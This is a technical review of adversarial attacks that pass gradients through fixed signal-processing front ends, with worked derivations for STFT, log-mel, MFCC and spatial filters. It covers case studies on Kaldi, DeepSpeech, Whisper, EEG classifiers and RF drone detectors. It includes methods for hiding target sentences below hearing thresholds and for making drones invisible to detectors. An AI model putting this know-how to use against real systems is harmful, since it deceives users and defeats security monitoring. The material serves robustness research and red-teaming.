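# Adversarial attacks on neural networks through differentiable signal-processing front ends

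## What is a signal-processing front end, and what does it mean to attack through one?

A signal-processing front end is the set of fixed processing stages between a recorded signal and a trained classifier. Speech recognisers usually have one, as do systems that classify the electrical activity of the brain (EEG), the heart (ECG) or the muscles (EMG). The neural network receives a filtered, rescaled and often transformed version of the recording. An adversarial attack through the front end is a small change to the recording itself, computed so that the network gives a wrong answer after the changed recording has passed through every stage.

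### From sensor to classifier

*On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* (Zhang and Wu, 2019) gives a simple example of a front end, in which a brain-computer interface (BCI) processes brain signals for a convolutional neural network (CNN). A person watches six images flash in random order on a laptop, and the CNN uses the brain's response to predict whether each flash showed the target image. Thirty-two scalp channels record voltage 2,048 times a second. A band-pass filter keeps the frequencies between 1 and 40 Hz, and the software then reduces the rate to 256 samples a second. It extracts the second of signal after each flash, subtracts the mean, divides by 10 and clips the result to the range from −5 to 5. This reduces one second of signal from 65,536 numbers to the 8,192 that the CNN receives.

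Many EEG chains also contain a spatial filter, which computes a weighted sum of samples taken from different sensor channels at the same time. *EEG-Based Imagined Speech Decoding Using a Hybrid CNN-SNN Architecture* (2026) uses a simple one, the common average reference, which subtracts the mean of all channels from each channel at each instant. It sits between a notch filter that removes 50 Hz mains hum and a normalisation by mean and standard deviation. If an attacker adds the same waveform to every channel, the subtraction removes it.

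Audio chains more often convert the signal into a representation of frequency over time. *Regularizing Learnable Feature Extraction for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Vieting, Kannen and colleagues, 2025) uses the short-time Fourier transform (STFT), which takes Fourier transforms of overlapping frames, here 25 milliseconds long and 10 milliseconds apart. It then squares the magnitudes, sums them into 80 bands spaced roughly to match human hearing, takes logarithms and normalises. The result is a log-mel spectrogram, which *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR* (2025) calls arguably the most common input to speech recognisers today. Applying a cosine transform to the log-mel values gives mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), the features at the centre of the dispute described below.

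Engineers fix these stages, rather than letting a network learn them, partly because they already know something about the signal. *AdaBrain-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for brain-signal models, filters EEG to 0.1–75 Hz because that band contains the familiar brain rhythms and excludes most slow drifts and high-frequency noise. For audio, *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?* (Zhang, Wickramasinghe and colleagues, 2025) explains that the mel spacing imitates human pitch perception and the logarithm imitates the ear's response to loudness.

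The other reason is scarce data. Vieting and colleagues trained speech recognisers on 311 hours of telephone calls, and the version with a learned front end overfitted. It got 12.4% of test words wrong, against 11.5% with log-mel features. The learned version nearly matched log-mel, at 11.3% against 11.2%, only after they distorted the training audio and masked parts of it before feature extraction.

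The case for fixed stages has weaknesses. *NanoSleep* (2026), a sleep-stage classifier, learns the cutoffs of its band-pass filters because hand-picked ones may discard useful frequencies. *Same Brain, Different Prediction* (2026) cites a comparison of 4,800 EEG models in which filtering alone often beat more elaborate cleaning. Filtering itself does seem to help, though. In *iMINDBench* (2026), a benchmark of recordings from inside the skull, leaving out a 0.5 Hz high-pass filter lowered the mean ROC-AUC (where guessing scores 0.5) from 0.612 to 0.589. These arguments all concern accuracy on inputs that no attacker has altered. Nobody in this literature chose a band-pass filter to stop an attacker, so any protection it provides is accidental.

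### Adversarial examples and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The change is the perturbation, written δ, and the budget ε is the largest perturbation allowed. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation of why such small changes work. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. An attacker who moves every input by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, shifts the sum by εmn. The shift grows with n even though ε stays fixed. Gong and Poellabauer (2017), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, pointed out that this suits audio well, because thirty seconds at 44.1 kHz is more than a million inputs.

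A perturbation budget must specify how the perturbation is measured. The max norm, or L∞, is the largest change to any single sample. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) uses both on waveforms, with a max-norm limit of 30 (presumably in 16-bit units, where values run to about 32,768) and an L2 limit of 6,400. In a three-second clip at 16 kHz, changing every sample by 30 gives an L2 norm of about 6,570, so the two limits nearly coincide for that perturbation. But the L2 limit also allows a much larger change concentrated in a short stretch, which the max-norm limit rules out. Signal researchers often prefer the signal-to-perturbation ratio (SPR), which is signal power divided by perturbation power, in decibels. A higher SPR means a fainter perturbation. One must also decide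 whether the budget should apply to the raw signal or to the features.

To find a good perturbation within the budget, the attacker uses the loss L, the same measure of error that guided the network's training. The gradient of L with respect to the input gives the direction in which each sample should move to increase the error. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step in that direction, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

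$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

Here f is the classifier, x the input and y its correct label. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, repeats smaller steps of size α:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)\big)\Big)$$

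S is the set of allowed perturbations, and Π returns the result to that set after each step. Under the max norm, Π clips each sample's total change to ±ε. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from handwritten digits and small photographs, so it may not carry over to a pipeline with filters and logarithms in front.

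Both formulas describe an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance and takes gradient steps that lower the loss for that label. An impostor trying to pass as a particular speaker needs a targeted attack.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole pipeline, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Zhang and Wu add a gray-box case, in which the attacker has the training data but not the model. The attacker trains a substitute model and hopes that perturbations made for it also work on the original. White-box attacks are worth studying even though they may seem unrealistic because, as Zhang and Wu point out, a designer who wants to know the worst case has white-box access.

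### Putting the front end into the gradient

Write F for the front end, so that the whole pipeline is f(F(x)), and let z = F(x) be the features. An attack through the front end searches for a δ within the budget that makes L(f(F(x + δ)), y) large. The chain rule of calculus supplies the gradient:

$$\nabla_x L(f(F(x)), y) = J_F(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(f(z), y)$$

The last factor is how strongly the loss responds to each feature, and any deep-learning library computes it. J_F is the Jacobian of the front end, a matrix with one row for each feature and one column for each raw sample. Each entry is the rate at which that feature changes with that sample. Multiplying by the transpose of J_F sums each raw sample's effects on the loss through all the features. Software computes this product from the last stage of the front end back to the first, without writing out the full matrix. FGSM and PGD then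 run as before, with f(F(x)) in place of f(x).

Gradients can pass through F even though it was not trained, because a fixed filter has a derivative with respect to its input just as a learned one does. In *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on models that combine audio with other inputs, the pipeline adds the perturbation to the waveform, normalises the amplitude and computes a 128-band mel filterbank, and gradients flow back through all these steps to the perturbation. Existing attack software may not support a particular setup, however. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), which studies a classifier for particle-accelerator equipment, found that existing tools could not handle the combination of input-dependent normalisation and structured noise limits it needed. The paper therefore wrote both as an extra differentiable layer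 in front of the network, after which ordinary attacks could run unchanged.

The rule works only if every stage has a usable derivative. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) deals with a stage that has none, an audio codec that replaces each value with the nearest entry in a codebook. The attacker must substitute a smooth approximation in the backward pass, and the quality of that approximation limits the strength of the attack.

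### Three places to act

An attacker can act at the sensor, on the raw digital signal or on the features.

At the sensor, the attacker plays a sound into the room or induces a voltage in an electrode lead, and the perturbation has to survive the physical path to the front end. An attacker who targets the raw digital signal instead changes the samples after digitisation and before the first filter, which requires access to the device. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a review of security in neurotechnology, describes how an adversary can gain such access by replacing a device's firmware during manufacture, distribution or a routine update.

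Zhang and Wu assume an attacker who acts later in the pipeline, through a "jamming module" placed between preprocessing and the classifier. They argue that this is practical because many brain-computer interfaces send preprocessed EEG to a phone, a computer or the cloud. They call the CNN's input the raw EEG signal, which can mislead because the signal has already been band-pass filtered and normalised. By the definitions used here, their attack is in feature space, even though the features still look like voltage traces. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) also adds its perturbation after a transform, to the complex STFT of a recording.

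A perturbation in feature space may not correspond to any possible recording. Testing a network on perturbed features shows how it responds to them, but not whether anyone could produce those features by changing the signal.

### The dispute over MFCCs

In *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015) attacked music classifiers by taking gradient steps on magnitude spectra. Neighbouring frames overlapped by half, so their spectra depended on some of the same samples, and an arbitrarily altered sequence of spectra generally matched no waveform. After each step, they rebuilt a waveform using the original's phase and recomputed the spectra from it. One network's accuracy fell from 0.63 to 0.03, with perturbations averaging 37.8 dB below the signal as measured on the spectra.

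Two years later, *Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) attacked a speech recogniser that took spectrograms as input. Cisse and colleagues report playing adversarial clips to about 100 listeners, who could tell them from the originals 53.73% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They also played clips to the Google Voice application on a phone, which transcribed them badly. Their section on speech does not explain how they turned the altered spectrograms back into sound. These tests used audio, so the usual account of the work is too simple. That account comes from *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues, 2018), which says the Houdini team could not pass gradients back through the audio transform and so produced adversarial spectrograms but no adversarial audio. Cisse and colleagues found targeted attacks hard, and succeeded mainly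 when the target phrase sounded like the original.

Gong and Poellabauer objected to perturbing features and then rebuilding audio from them. An MFCC vector compresses 160 to 320 samples into 13 to 39 numbers, so rebuilding audio from it adds an error that can exceed the perturbation. The smallest change in features may also be far from the smallest change in the waveform. They instead attacked a network that took waveforms directly, which avoided the front end but did not solve the problem of differentiating it.

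Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) wrote in *Did you hear that?* that the spectrogram and MFCC layers "are not differentiable" and that there was no efficient way to compute a gradient through them. They therefore used a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. It starts with many copies of a clip, each with random noise in the eight least significant bits of some of its 16-bit samples. It scores each copy by the probability the classifier assigns to the target word, mixes high-scoring copies together, occasionally adds fresh noise, and repeats for at most 500 rounds. Against a classifier of single spoken commands, 87% of 4,500 targeted attempts succeeded, with a median time of 37 seconds. When 23 listeners labelled successful clips, 89% of their labels named the original word.

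That was a real black-box attack, but its premise was wrong. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) differentiated through the MFCC transform, from the loss to the audio samples. They attacked DeepSpeech, an open-source speech-to-text network. They minimised the squared size of the perturbation plus a penalty for any transcription other than the target, under a loudness cap that they lowered each time they found a solution. They tried ten randomly chosen wrong phrases on each of 100 recordings and got the exact target phrase every time. On average, the perturbation's peak was 31 dB below the signal's, or about one thirty-fifth of its amplitude.

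Researchers disagreed about whether the MFCC computation is differentiable, probably because ordinary training gave them no reason to write a backward pass for it. As Alzantot and colleagues point out, training a speech network treats the MFCCs as input, so it never requires a gradient through them. Black-box attacks remained useful for attackers without access to the model, but had limited success. Taori and colleagues combined a genetic algorithm with estimated gradients against DeepSpeech and hit the exact target phrase in 35% of cases.

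Carlini and Wagner's result had limits. FGSM could cause errors but could not produce a chosen phrase. The loss fell at first and then levelled off, which they attributed to the nonlinearity of the MFCC computation and of the network's recurrent layers. Their perturbations also stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. By 2018, an attack had used the chain rule to compute gradients through a front end and alter the digital waveform, but for one recogniser and with full knowledge of the system. It remained to be seen how well such attacks would work on other signals, with less knowledge or through a real sensor, and whether the front end, which nobody designed as a defence, offers any protection.

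## How does a gradient pass back through a spectral front end?

In 2018, Carlini and Wagner differentiated through the MFCC transform, and a group in Bochum did the same for a simpler front end and published the derivation. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) attacked Kaldi, an open-source toolkit for building speech recognisers. Their front end has four stages: a window, a Fourier transform, a squared magnitude and a logarithm. They rebuilt these as four fixed layers in front of Kaldi's neural network. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, could then continue past the network's usual input to the audio samples.

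Schönherr and colleagues altered only the waveform, so they needed just the derivative of each stage's output with respect to its input. Unlike attacks that alter the spectra, theirs did not involve running the front end in reverse.

### From the log spectrum back to the samples

The front end cuts the samples x(m) into frames of N samples, each starting R samples after the one before. For frame t, the four stages are:

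$$x_w(t,n) = w(n)\,x(tR+n)$$

$$X(t,k) = \sum_{0 \le n < N} \Big[\cos\tfrac{2\pi kn}{N} - i\,\sin\tfrac{2\pi kn}{N}\Big]\,x_w(t,n)$$

$$P(t,k) = a(t,k)^2 + b(t,k)^2$$

$$z(t,k) = \ln P(t,k)$$

The window w(n) is a fixed set of weights that usually tapers the frame towards its ends. The index k numbers the frequency bins, and a and b are the real and imaginary parts of X. The backward pass starts from g(t,k), the rate at which the loss changes with each feature z(t,k), and goes through the stages in reverse order.

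The logarithm has derivative 1/P, so the gradient g becomes g/P as it passes back through it. The squared magnitude P has derivative 2a with respect to the real part a and 2b with respect to the imaginary part b. Schönherr and colleagues note that its derivative with respect to the complex number X is not well defined, so they treat a and b as separate real numbers. Each bin then has two gradient components, 2ag/P and 2bg/P.

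The Fourier transform sums the samples with fixed weights. Sample n enters a with weight cos(2πkn/N) and b with weight −sin(2πkn/N), so the backward pass multiplies the gradients with respect to a and b by those weights and adds the results over all the bins. The window multiplies each sample by a fixed number, and the backward pass multiplies that sample's gradient by the same number.

Schönherr and colleagues write these derivatives frame by frame. When frames overlap, a sample belongs to several of them, and its gradient is the sum of what it receives from each:

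$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x(m)} = \sum_{t} w(n) \sum_{k} \frac{2\,g(t,k)}{P(t,k)} \Big[ a(t,k)\cos\tfrac{2\pi kn}{N} - b(t,k)\sin\tfrac{2\pi kn}{N} \Big], \qquad n = m - tR$$

The outer sum runs over the frames that contain sample m. The inner sum is an inverse Fourier transform, apart from a constant factor, so the backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass.

Speech front ends discard the phase, so anyone who reconstructs audio from an altered spectrogram has to guess it. With this formula the attacker doesn't have to, because a and b from the forward pass contain the phase of the current signal.

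Overlap and windowing together determine how much influence each sample has. The commonly used Hann window rises from zero to one and falls back as a squared sine, so its weight is below 0.1 in the first and last tenth of the frame. If the frames do not overlap, about a fifth of the samples barely affect any feature and so have very small gradients. If they overlap by half or more, a sample near the edge of one frame is near the middle of another.

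Most speech and music classifiers have one or two further stages, and both are matrix multiplications. A mel filterbank is a matrix M whose rows hold the weights of the bands, so band j has energy m_j, the sum over k of M_jk P(k). To go back through any fixed matrix, software multiplies by its transpose. If the logarithm follows the mel stage, as it usually does, the sensitivity of the loss to the power in one bin is:

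$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial P(k)} = \sum_j M_{jk}\,\frac{g_j}{m_j}$$

where g_j is now the sensitivity to the log energy of band j. The division is by the energy of the band and no longer by the power of the single bin. A nearly empty bin inside a loud band therefore gets no special boost. This makes log-mel gradients better behaved than those of a plain log spectrum, at least where the bands are wide.

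To compute MFCCs, the front end also applies a cosine transform, which multiplies the log-mel values by a matrix D. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by the transpose of D. If the front end keeps only the first 13 coefficients, it uses only the first 13 rows of D. The gradient then has no component along changes to the log-mel values that leave those coefficients the same, which is correct because such changes don't affect the network's input.

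### A frame of four samples

For example, with no taper (w(n) = 1 throughout), the frame (1, 0, −1, 0) has the Fourier transform X(0) = 0, X(1) = 2, X(2) = 0 and X(3) = 2. Bin 3 mirrors bin 1, as it does for any real signal, so software normally drops it.

Suppose the loss is just the log power in bin 1, so that g is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The real part a is 2, the imaginary part b is 0, and the power P is 4. The gradient at sample n is then (2/4) × 2 × cos(πn/2), which gives (1, 0, −1, 0). The gradient equals the frame itself. That makes sense, because the quickest way to raise the power of a cosine is to add more of the same cosine. (In decibels, every entry would be 4.34 times larger.)

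Scaling the frame down by a factor of 100, to (0.01, 0, −0.01, 0), reduces X(1) to 0.02 and the power to 0.0004. The gradient grows by the same factor of 100, to (100, 0, −100, 0).

Bin 0 holds the sum of the samples, which is zero here, so its power is zero and its log power is minus infinity. The formula for the gradient then gives 0/0. If the front end includes a floor, meaning a small positive value that keeps the logarithm finite, the gradient in bin 0 is exactly zero.

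### Quiet bins, floors and square roots

In general, each bin adds a sinusoid of amplitude 2|g|/|X| to the frame's gradient. If the network is equally sensitive to two bins and one is 40 dB quieter, the quiet one contributes a hundred times as much. PGD under a max-norm budget keeps only the sign of the gradient at each sample, so the gradient's overall scale has no effect. The relative sizes of the bins' contributions still determine the shape of the perturbation, so quiet bins influence it more than loud bins to which the network is equally sensitive.

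The same small perturbation changes the log power of a quiet bin much more than that of a loud one. If an attacker adds (0.01, 0, −0.01, 0) to the loud frame above, the log power in bin 1 rises by 0.02. Adding it to the quiet frame raises the log power by 1.39, about seventy times as much, although the linear estimate from the gradient is 2. That estimate is accurate only for changes much smaller than what the bin already contains, so the largest gradients are accurate over the shortest distances. An attack that takes a single long step should therefore do badly against such a front end, while one that takes many short steps should do well.

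Some designers set the floor by adding a small constant ε to the power before taking the logarithm. In bin 0 of the example, the slope is then 2a/(a² + ε). It is zero when the bin is exactly empty but rises steeply to 1/√ε as a grows to √ε, so a little random noise at the start of the attack restores the gradient. Other designers use a clamp, which replaces any power below ε with ε. The slope is then exactly zero everywhere below the floor, so noise too weak to lift the power above ε doesn't restore the gradient.

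OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, has two clamps. A copy of its front-end code on Hugging Face first raises any mel power below 10⁻¹⁰ to that value and takes a base-10 logarithm. It then raises any log value more than 8 below the clip's maximum to exactly 8 below it, which limits the range to 80 dB, according to Mintlify's documentation page *log mel spectrogram*. The second clamp sets the higher floor whenever the clip's largest mel power exceeds 0.01.

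The second clamp sets each raised value to the maximum minus 8, so these values change whenever the maximum changes. The backward pass therefore sends all their sensitivities to the loudest time-frequency cell in the clip instead of setting them to zero.

Whisper also pads recordings shorter than 30 seconds with zeros. The padded samples have no gradient at first, so an attacker who wanted to perturb them would have to start with noise loud enough to exceed the floor.

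Some front ends use the magnitude |X| instead of the power, which adds a square root whose derivative, 1/(2√P), is infinite at zero. The combined slope from a or b to the magnitude never exceeds 1, but software that multiplies the derivatives one stage at a time computes infinity times zero at that point and gets "not a number". The sum over bins then spreads that result to every sample in the frame. Coqui's text-to-speech toolkit avoids this by clamping the power to at least 10⁻⁸ before the root, which makes the gradient zero below that level. Schönherr and colleagues kept the squared magnitude, so they did not have this problem.

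Where a clamp makes the gradient zero, replacing the clamp with a smooth approximation in the backward pass can help an attacker, as it does with audio codecs. This method is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

### Checking the derivative

A faulty backward pass may still run without any error message. The attack is then weak, and a tester could easily mistake the weakness for robustness. The standard safeguard is a finite-difference check, which compares the computed gradient with the measured effect of a small change. The tester picks a random direction v in the raw signal and a small step h, and compares the two sides of:

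$$\frac{L(x+hv)-L(x-hv)}{2h} \approx \nabla_x L \cdot v$$

The left side uses only the forward pass, so a mistake in the backward pass cannot affect it. If the gradient is correct, halving h reduces the difference between the two sides to about a quarter, until rounding error dominates.

A common mistake in backpropagating through the Fourier transform is to get the sign of the sine term wrong, and some test signals won't expose it. With the frame (1, 0, −1, 0), b is zero in bin 1, so the sine term drops out and the error has no effect. For the frame (1, 1, −1, 0), X(1) is 2 − i and the power is 5. The correct gradient of the log power is (0.8, 0.4, −0.8, −0.4), while the faulty version gives (0.8, −0.4, −0.8, 0.4), which would lead an attacker to push the second and fourth samples the wrong way. Moving the second sample up and down by 0.001 gives a measured slope of 0.400, which rules out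 the faulty version.

The test should also use a recording that spans several frames, because a single frame cannot reveal whether the code fails to add the contributions from overlapping frames. The step must be small compared with the quietest bins that matter, or the curvature of the logarithm will make the comparison inaccurate.

The check can catch only incorrect derivatives. Below a clamp, the true and computed slopes are both zero, so the check passes even though the gradient doesn't show an attacker how to change the input.

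### Hiding a sentence from listeners

Schönherr and colleagues used their gradient for a targeted attack, which aimed to make Kaldi output a sentence they had chosen. In one example, Kaldi transcribed a recording about the cost of a Disney building project as "I am a space invader coming for you". They trained Kaldi on more than 80 hours of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*, with a vocabulary of over 100,000 words. They had full knowledge of the system and fed it the audio files directly, without a loudspeaker or microphone.

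They measured success by the target word error rate, which counts the words the recogniser gets wrong, leaves out or adds, relative to the attacker's sentence. A lower rate means a more successful attack. The rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser that still transcribes the original speech adds words that are not in the target.

With the plain gradient and 500 steps on each of 70 recordings, the target word error rate was 1.43%, meaning nearly every word came out as intended, but the added noise was plainly audible. To hide it, Schönherr and colleagues used the model of hearing from MP3 compression. A loud sound masks quieter sounds close to it in frequency, and the model estimates how much energy can be added at each time and frequency before a listener notices.

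They applied these hearing thresholds in the middle of the backward pass, between the magnitude and Fourier transform stages, where the gradient has one entry for each time and frequency. They multiplied each entry by a factor between 0 and 1 that shrank as the perturbation approached the threshold there, then passed the gradient back to the waveform. Differentiating stage by stage therefore lets an attacker steer the perturbation in the spectrum, where hearing is easiest to describe, and still produce ordinary audio. The scaling slows the perturbation's growth but doesn't strictly limit it, so the perturbation can exceed the thresholds.

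The thresholds made the attack much harder. Schönherr and colleagues let the perturbation exceed them by a set number of decibels. With a tolerance of 20 dB, the target word error rate rose from 1.43% to 64.29%. Much of this increase came from timing. They had been dividing each recording into equal parts, one for each phonetic state of the target sentence, even where the audio sounded nothing like that state. They then switched to forced alignment, a Kaldi function that finds the timing of the target sentence that best fits the existing audio. This lowered the error rate to 36.43% and also reduced the audible noise.

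The next table gives their results for speech with forced alignment and 500 steps. The last column is their own measure of how far, on average, the perturbation exceeds the hearing thresholds.

| Tolerance above the hearing thresholds | Target word error rate | Audible excess |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 2.14% | 10.11 dB |
| 50 dB | 6.96% | 6.67 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.07% | 6.53 dB |
| 30 dB | 16.43% | 5.88 dB |
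| 20 dB | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.69% | 4.70 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.21% | 3.05 dB |

These figures make the attack look more fragile than it was, because every recording got the same fixed number of steps. In another test, Schönherr and colleagues let the attack run for up to 5,000 steps and stopped as soon as Kaldi produced the exact target sentence. They tried 100 random pairs of recording and target in each condition. The attack failed most often on music with no tolerance, for 9 of the 100 pairs, and it failed for 2 pairs on speech with a tolerance of 40 dB. An attack of 500 steps on ten seconds of audio took less than two minutes on a six-core desktop processor.

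They also ran two listening tests. In the first, 22 non-native English speakers typed out what they heard. They got 12.59% of the words wrong in the original recordings and 12.61% in the adversarial ones, and nobody picked up the hidden sentences. In the second, 30 people (three of whom were later excluded) rated the sound quality of several versions of a clip against the original. They rated the versions made with hearing thresholds clearly above those made without, but usually rated the original higher still.

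Listeners could not understand the hidden sentence, and the original speech stayed as clear as before, but many of them could hear a difference when they compared the altered clip with the original. Schönherr and colleagues point out that an ordinary victim has no original to compare with. Still, their abstract's phrase "barely distinguishable" fits only some of the clips. One set, of twittering birds, was rated close to the original. Defenders can also use the hearing model, as in Dompteur, a later recogniser that discards the parts of the sound that people cannot hear.

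### Musical instruments and drones

By 2020, standard software could compute the whole backward pass. Prinz and Flexer (2020), in *End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification*, built their front end from torchaudio, a library of differentiable audio operations. The front end computes a spectrogram with a 2,048-sample Hann window and a hop of 512, so each sample falls in four frames. It then sums the spectrogram into 100 mel bands, converts to decibels and normalises each band. A convolutional network sorts the output into twelve classes, such as accordion, gong and male singing.

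On 200 recordings, the classifier's accuracy was 0.835. A targeted attack adapted from Carlini and Wagner's reduced it to 0.201, with an average SPR of 44.2 dB on the recordings where it succeeded. White noise at an SPR of 42.2 dB left the accuracy at 0.79, so the damage came from the perturbation's shape rather than its energy. Prinz and Flexer stopped each attack at the first wrong answer, and the network's average confidence in those answers was only about 0.45. A more confident mistake would probably have needed a louder perturbation.

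Their comparison of methods fits the expected effect of the logarithm. PGD found adversarial versions of about 152 recordings at an average SPR of 40.1 dB. FGSM, which takes a single step, found 153, but only at −7.7 dB, where the perturbation has nearly six times the power of the music. FGSM is often the weaker attack on images too, and the experiment did not test the logarithm's effect separately. Still, a gap of almost 48 dB is hard to explain unless the gradient at the starting point poorly predicts how the loss changes beyond a short distance.

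The same derivatives work for radio. Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, attacked systems that detect drones from their radio transmissions. A receiver records an I/Q waveform, in which each sample is a complex number encoding the signal's strength and phase. The front end cuts this waveform into frames of 1,024 samples with a Hann window and no overlap, and takes the magnitude of each frame's Fourier transform. It converts the magnitudes to decibels with a small constant added inside the logarithm, clips them to a fixed range and rescales them to between 0 and 1. An object detector of the kind normally used on photographs is then run on the resulting image to detect drones.

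The backward pass is slightly simpler for a complex signal than for audio. The attacker keeps both the real and imaginary parts of the inverse Fourier transform, one for each half of the I/Q sample, instead of only the real part. Gazit and colleagues call the pipeline fully differentiable, which is fair, although the gradient is zero for any cell outside the clipping range.

They wanted the detector to miss one model of drone but still detect the others. One term of the loss lowered the detector's confidence wherever it had correctly found the target drone, and the other penalised any change in its scores for the rest. The perturbation was universal, meaning that one waveform had to work on every recording. It was 65,536 samples long, about half a millisecond at their sampling rate, and repeated in a loop. A transmitter in the field cannot be synchronised with the detector's frames, so they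 shifted the waveform by a random amount at each training step. The SPR was at least 10 dB, so the perturbation could have up to a tenth of the drone signal's power. That is far louder than the audio attacks above, but this perturbation does not have to be inaudible to people.

In digital tests at 10 dB, Gazit and colleagues added the waveform to recordings and scored five detectors by average precision, where 1 is perfect. For the Mavic 2 Zoom drone, the detectors scored from 0.90 to 0.98 without the attack, and random noise left the scores almost unchanged. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the attack lowered the scores to between 0 and 0.08, while the average for the other drones stayed at 0.81 or higher.

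A second waveform, generated using substitute detectors of all five designs trained on separate data, left scores between 0.23 and 0.54. It was less reliable on other drones. For the Mavic Pro, two of the five detectors still scored 0.90 and 0.92, so the attack effectively failed against those two.

Gazit and colleagues then transmitted the second waveform in an office, with the Mavic 2 Zoom switched on but not flying, 3, 5 or 7 metres from the receiving antenna. Without the attack, the detectors missed between 0.2% and 9.6% of the drone's signals. With it, they missed at least 99.5% in eleven of the fifteen combinations of detector and distance, and at least 71.5% in the other four. They missed at most 18.3% of the other drones' signals.

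The attack did better over the air than on a computer, probably because the two tests used different measures. The over-the-air tests counted a drone as missed if the detector's confidence fell below 0.4, while the computer tests used average precision, which also gives credit for low-confidence detections. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations, by contrast, had not survived being played through a loudspeaker. The radio attack had a much larger budget, did not have to produce a particular sentence, and allowed for timing errors from the start. The tests do not show which of these differences mattered, or how well the attack would work against a drone in flight at a realistic distance.

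### Recent speech recognisers

Modern speech recognisers train on far more data than the systems of 2018, but many still start from a log-mel spectrogram, and the gradient still passes through it. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) ran a version of PGD on the waveform against two Whisper models, with a limit on the peak that kept the SPR at 27 dB or above. They aimed only to make the transcription wrong. On Polish speech, the word error rate rose from 15.3% to 118.1% for Whisper-medium and from 13.4% to 128.0% for Whisper-large-v3-turbo.

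The attacker does not need the exact model. Many organisations take a public model and train it further on their own recordings. Nafez and colleagues did this with Whisper-medium, then attacked the private version with perturbations computed on the public one. The private version's word error rate rose from 9.6% to 86.7%.

Smaller perturbations also raise the error rate. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* includes a test of Whisper-base on English audiobooks without a codec. PGD could change each sample by at most a thousandth of the recording's peak, or 60 dB below it. It raised the word error rate from 5.25% to 38.46%, while random noise with the same limit gave 5.21%.

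The results of another recent attack could be mistaken for evidence that the log-mel front end protects Whisper. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that disturbs live speech. It takes the first second or more of a sentence, uses a language model to predict how the sentence will continue, and generates a perturbation for the next three seconds. At an SPR of 20 dB, it raised the word error rate of wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser made by Facebook, from 2.05% to 35.63%. That figure assumes the perturbation is ready instantly. The system took between 0.56 and 0.73 seconds, so the 18.89% measured with a one-second delay is more realistic.

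Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, the two recognisers that Xie and colleagues trained against, have no spectral front end. They take the waveform directly and learn their own filters, so the gradient that trained Xie and colleagues' system never passed through a spectrogram. The same perturbations had almost no effect on Whisper-small, whose word error rate stayed between 4.1% and 5.3%, compared with about 4% on clean speech.

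Xie and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Whisper's log-mel input differs from a learned filter bank, its decoder can use context to correct a damaged passage, and it processes up to 30 seconds of audio at once, most of it clean. They did not compute a perturbation against Whisper itself. In the two PGD results above, attackers did so for other sizes of Whisper, and the recogniser failed badly under smaller perturbations. Together, these results suggest that Whisper-small withstood perturbations made for a different kind of model, and that its front end would do little to stop an attacker who differentiated through it.

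## How does a gradient pass back through spatial filters and covariance features?

Speech recognisers usually work from a single channel, but EEG systems record from many electrodes at once, and much of their front end combines those channels. If the designer fixes the weights for combining them in advance, the backward pass is simpler than for a spectrogram. It requires more care when the front end computes eigenvectors or matrix logarithms anew for each recording.

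### Weighted sums of electrodes

Let X now stand for a whole recording, with one row for each channel and one column for each sample. A bank of spatial filters is a matrix W with one row per filter, and its output is Y = WX. If G holds the rate at which the loss changes with each entry of Y, the gradient with respect to the recording is:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial X} = W^{\top} G$$

The filters and their backward pass both act on each instant separately. Each channel's gradient is the sum of the gradients of all the filter outputs, weighted by that channel's coefficient in each filter.

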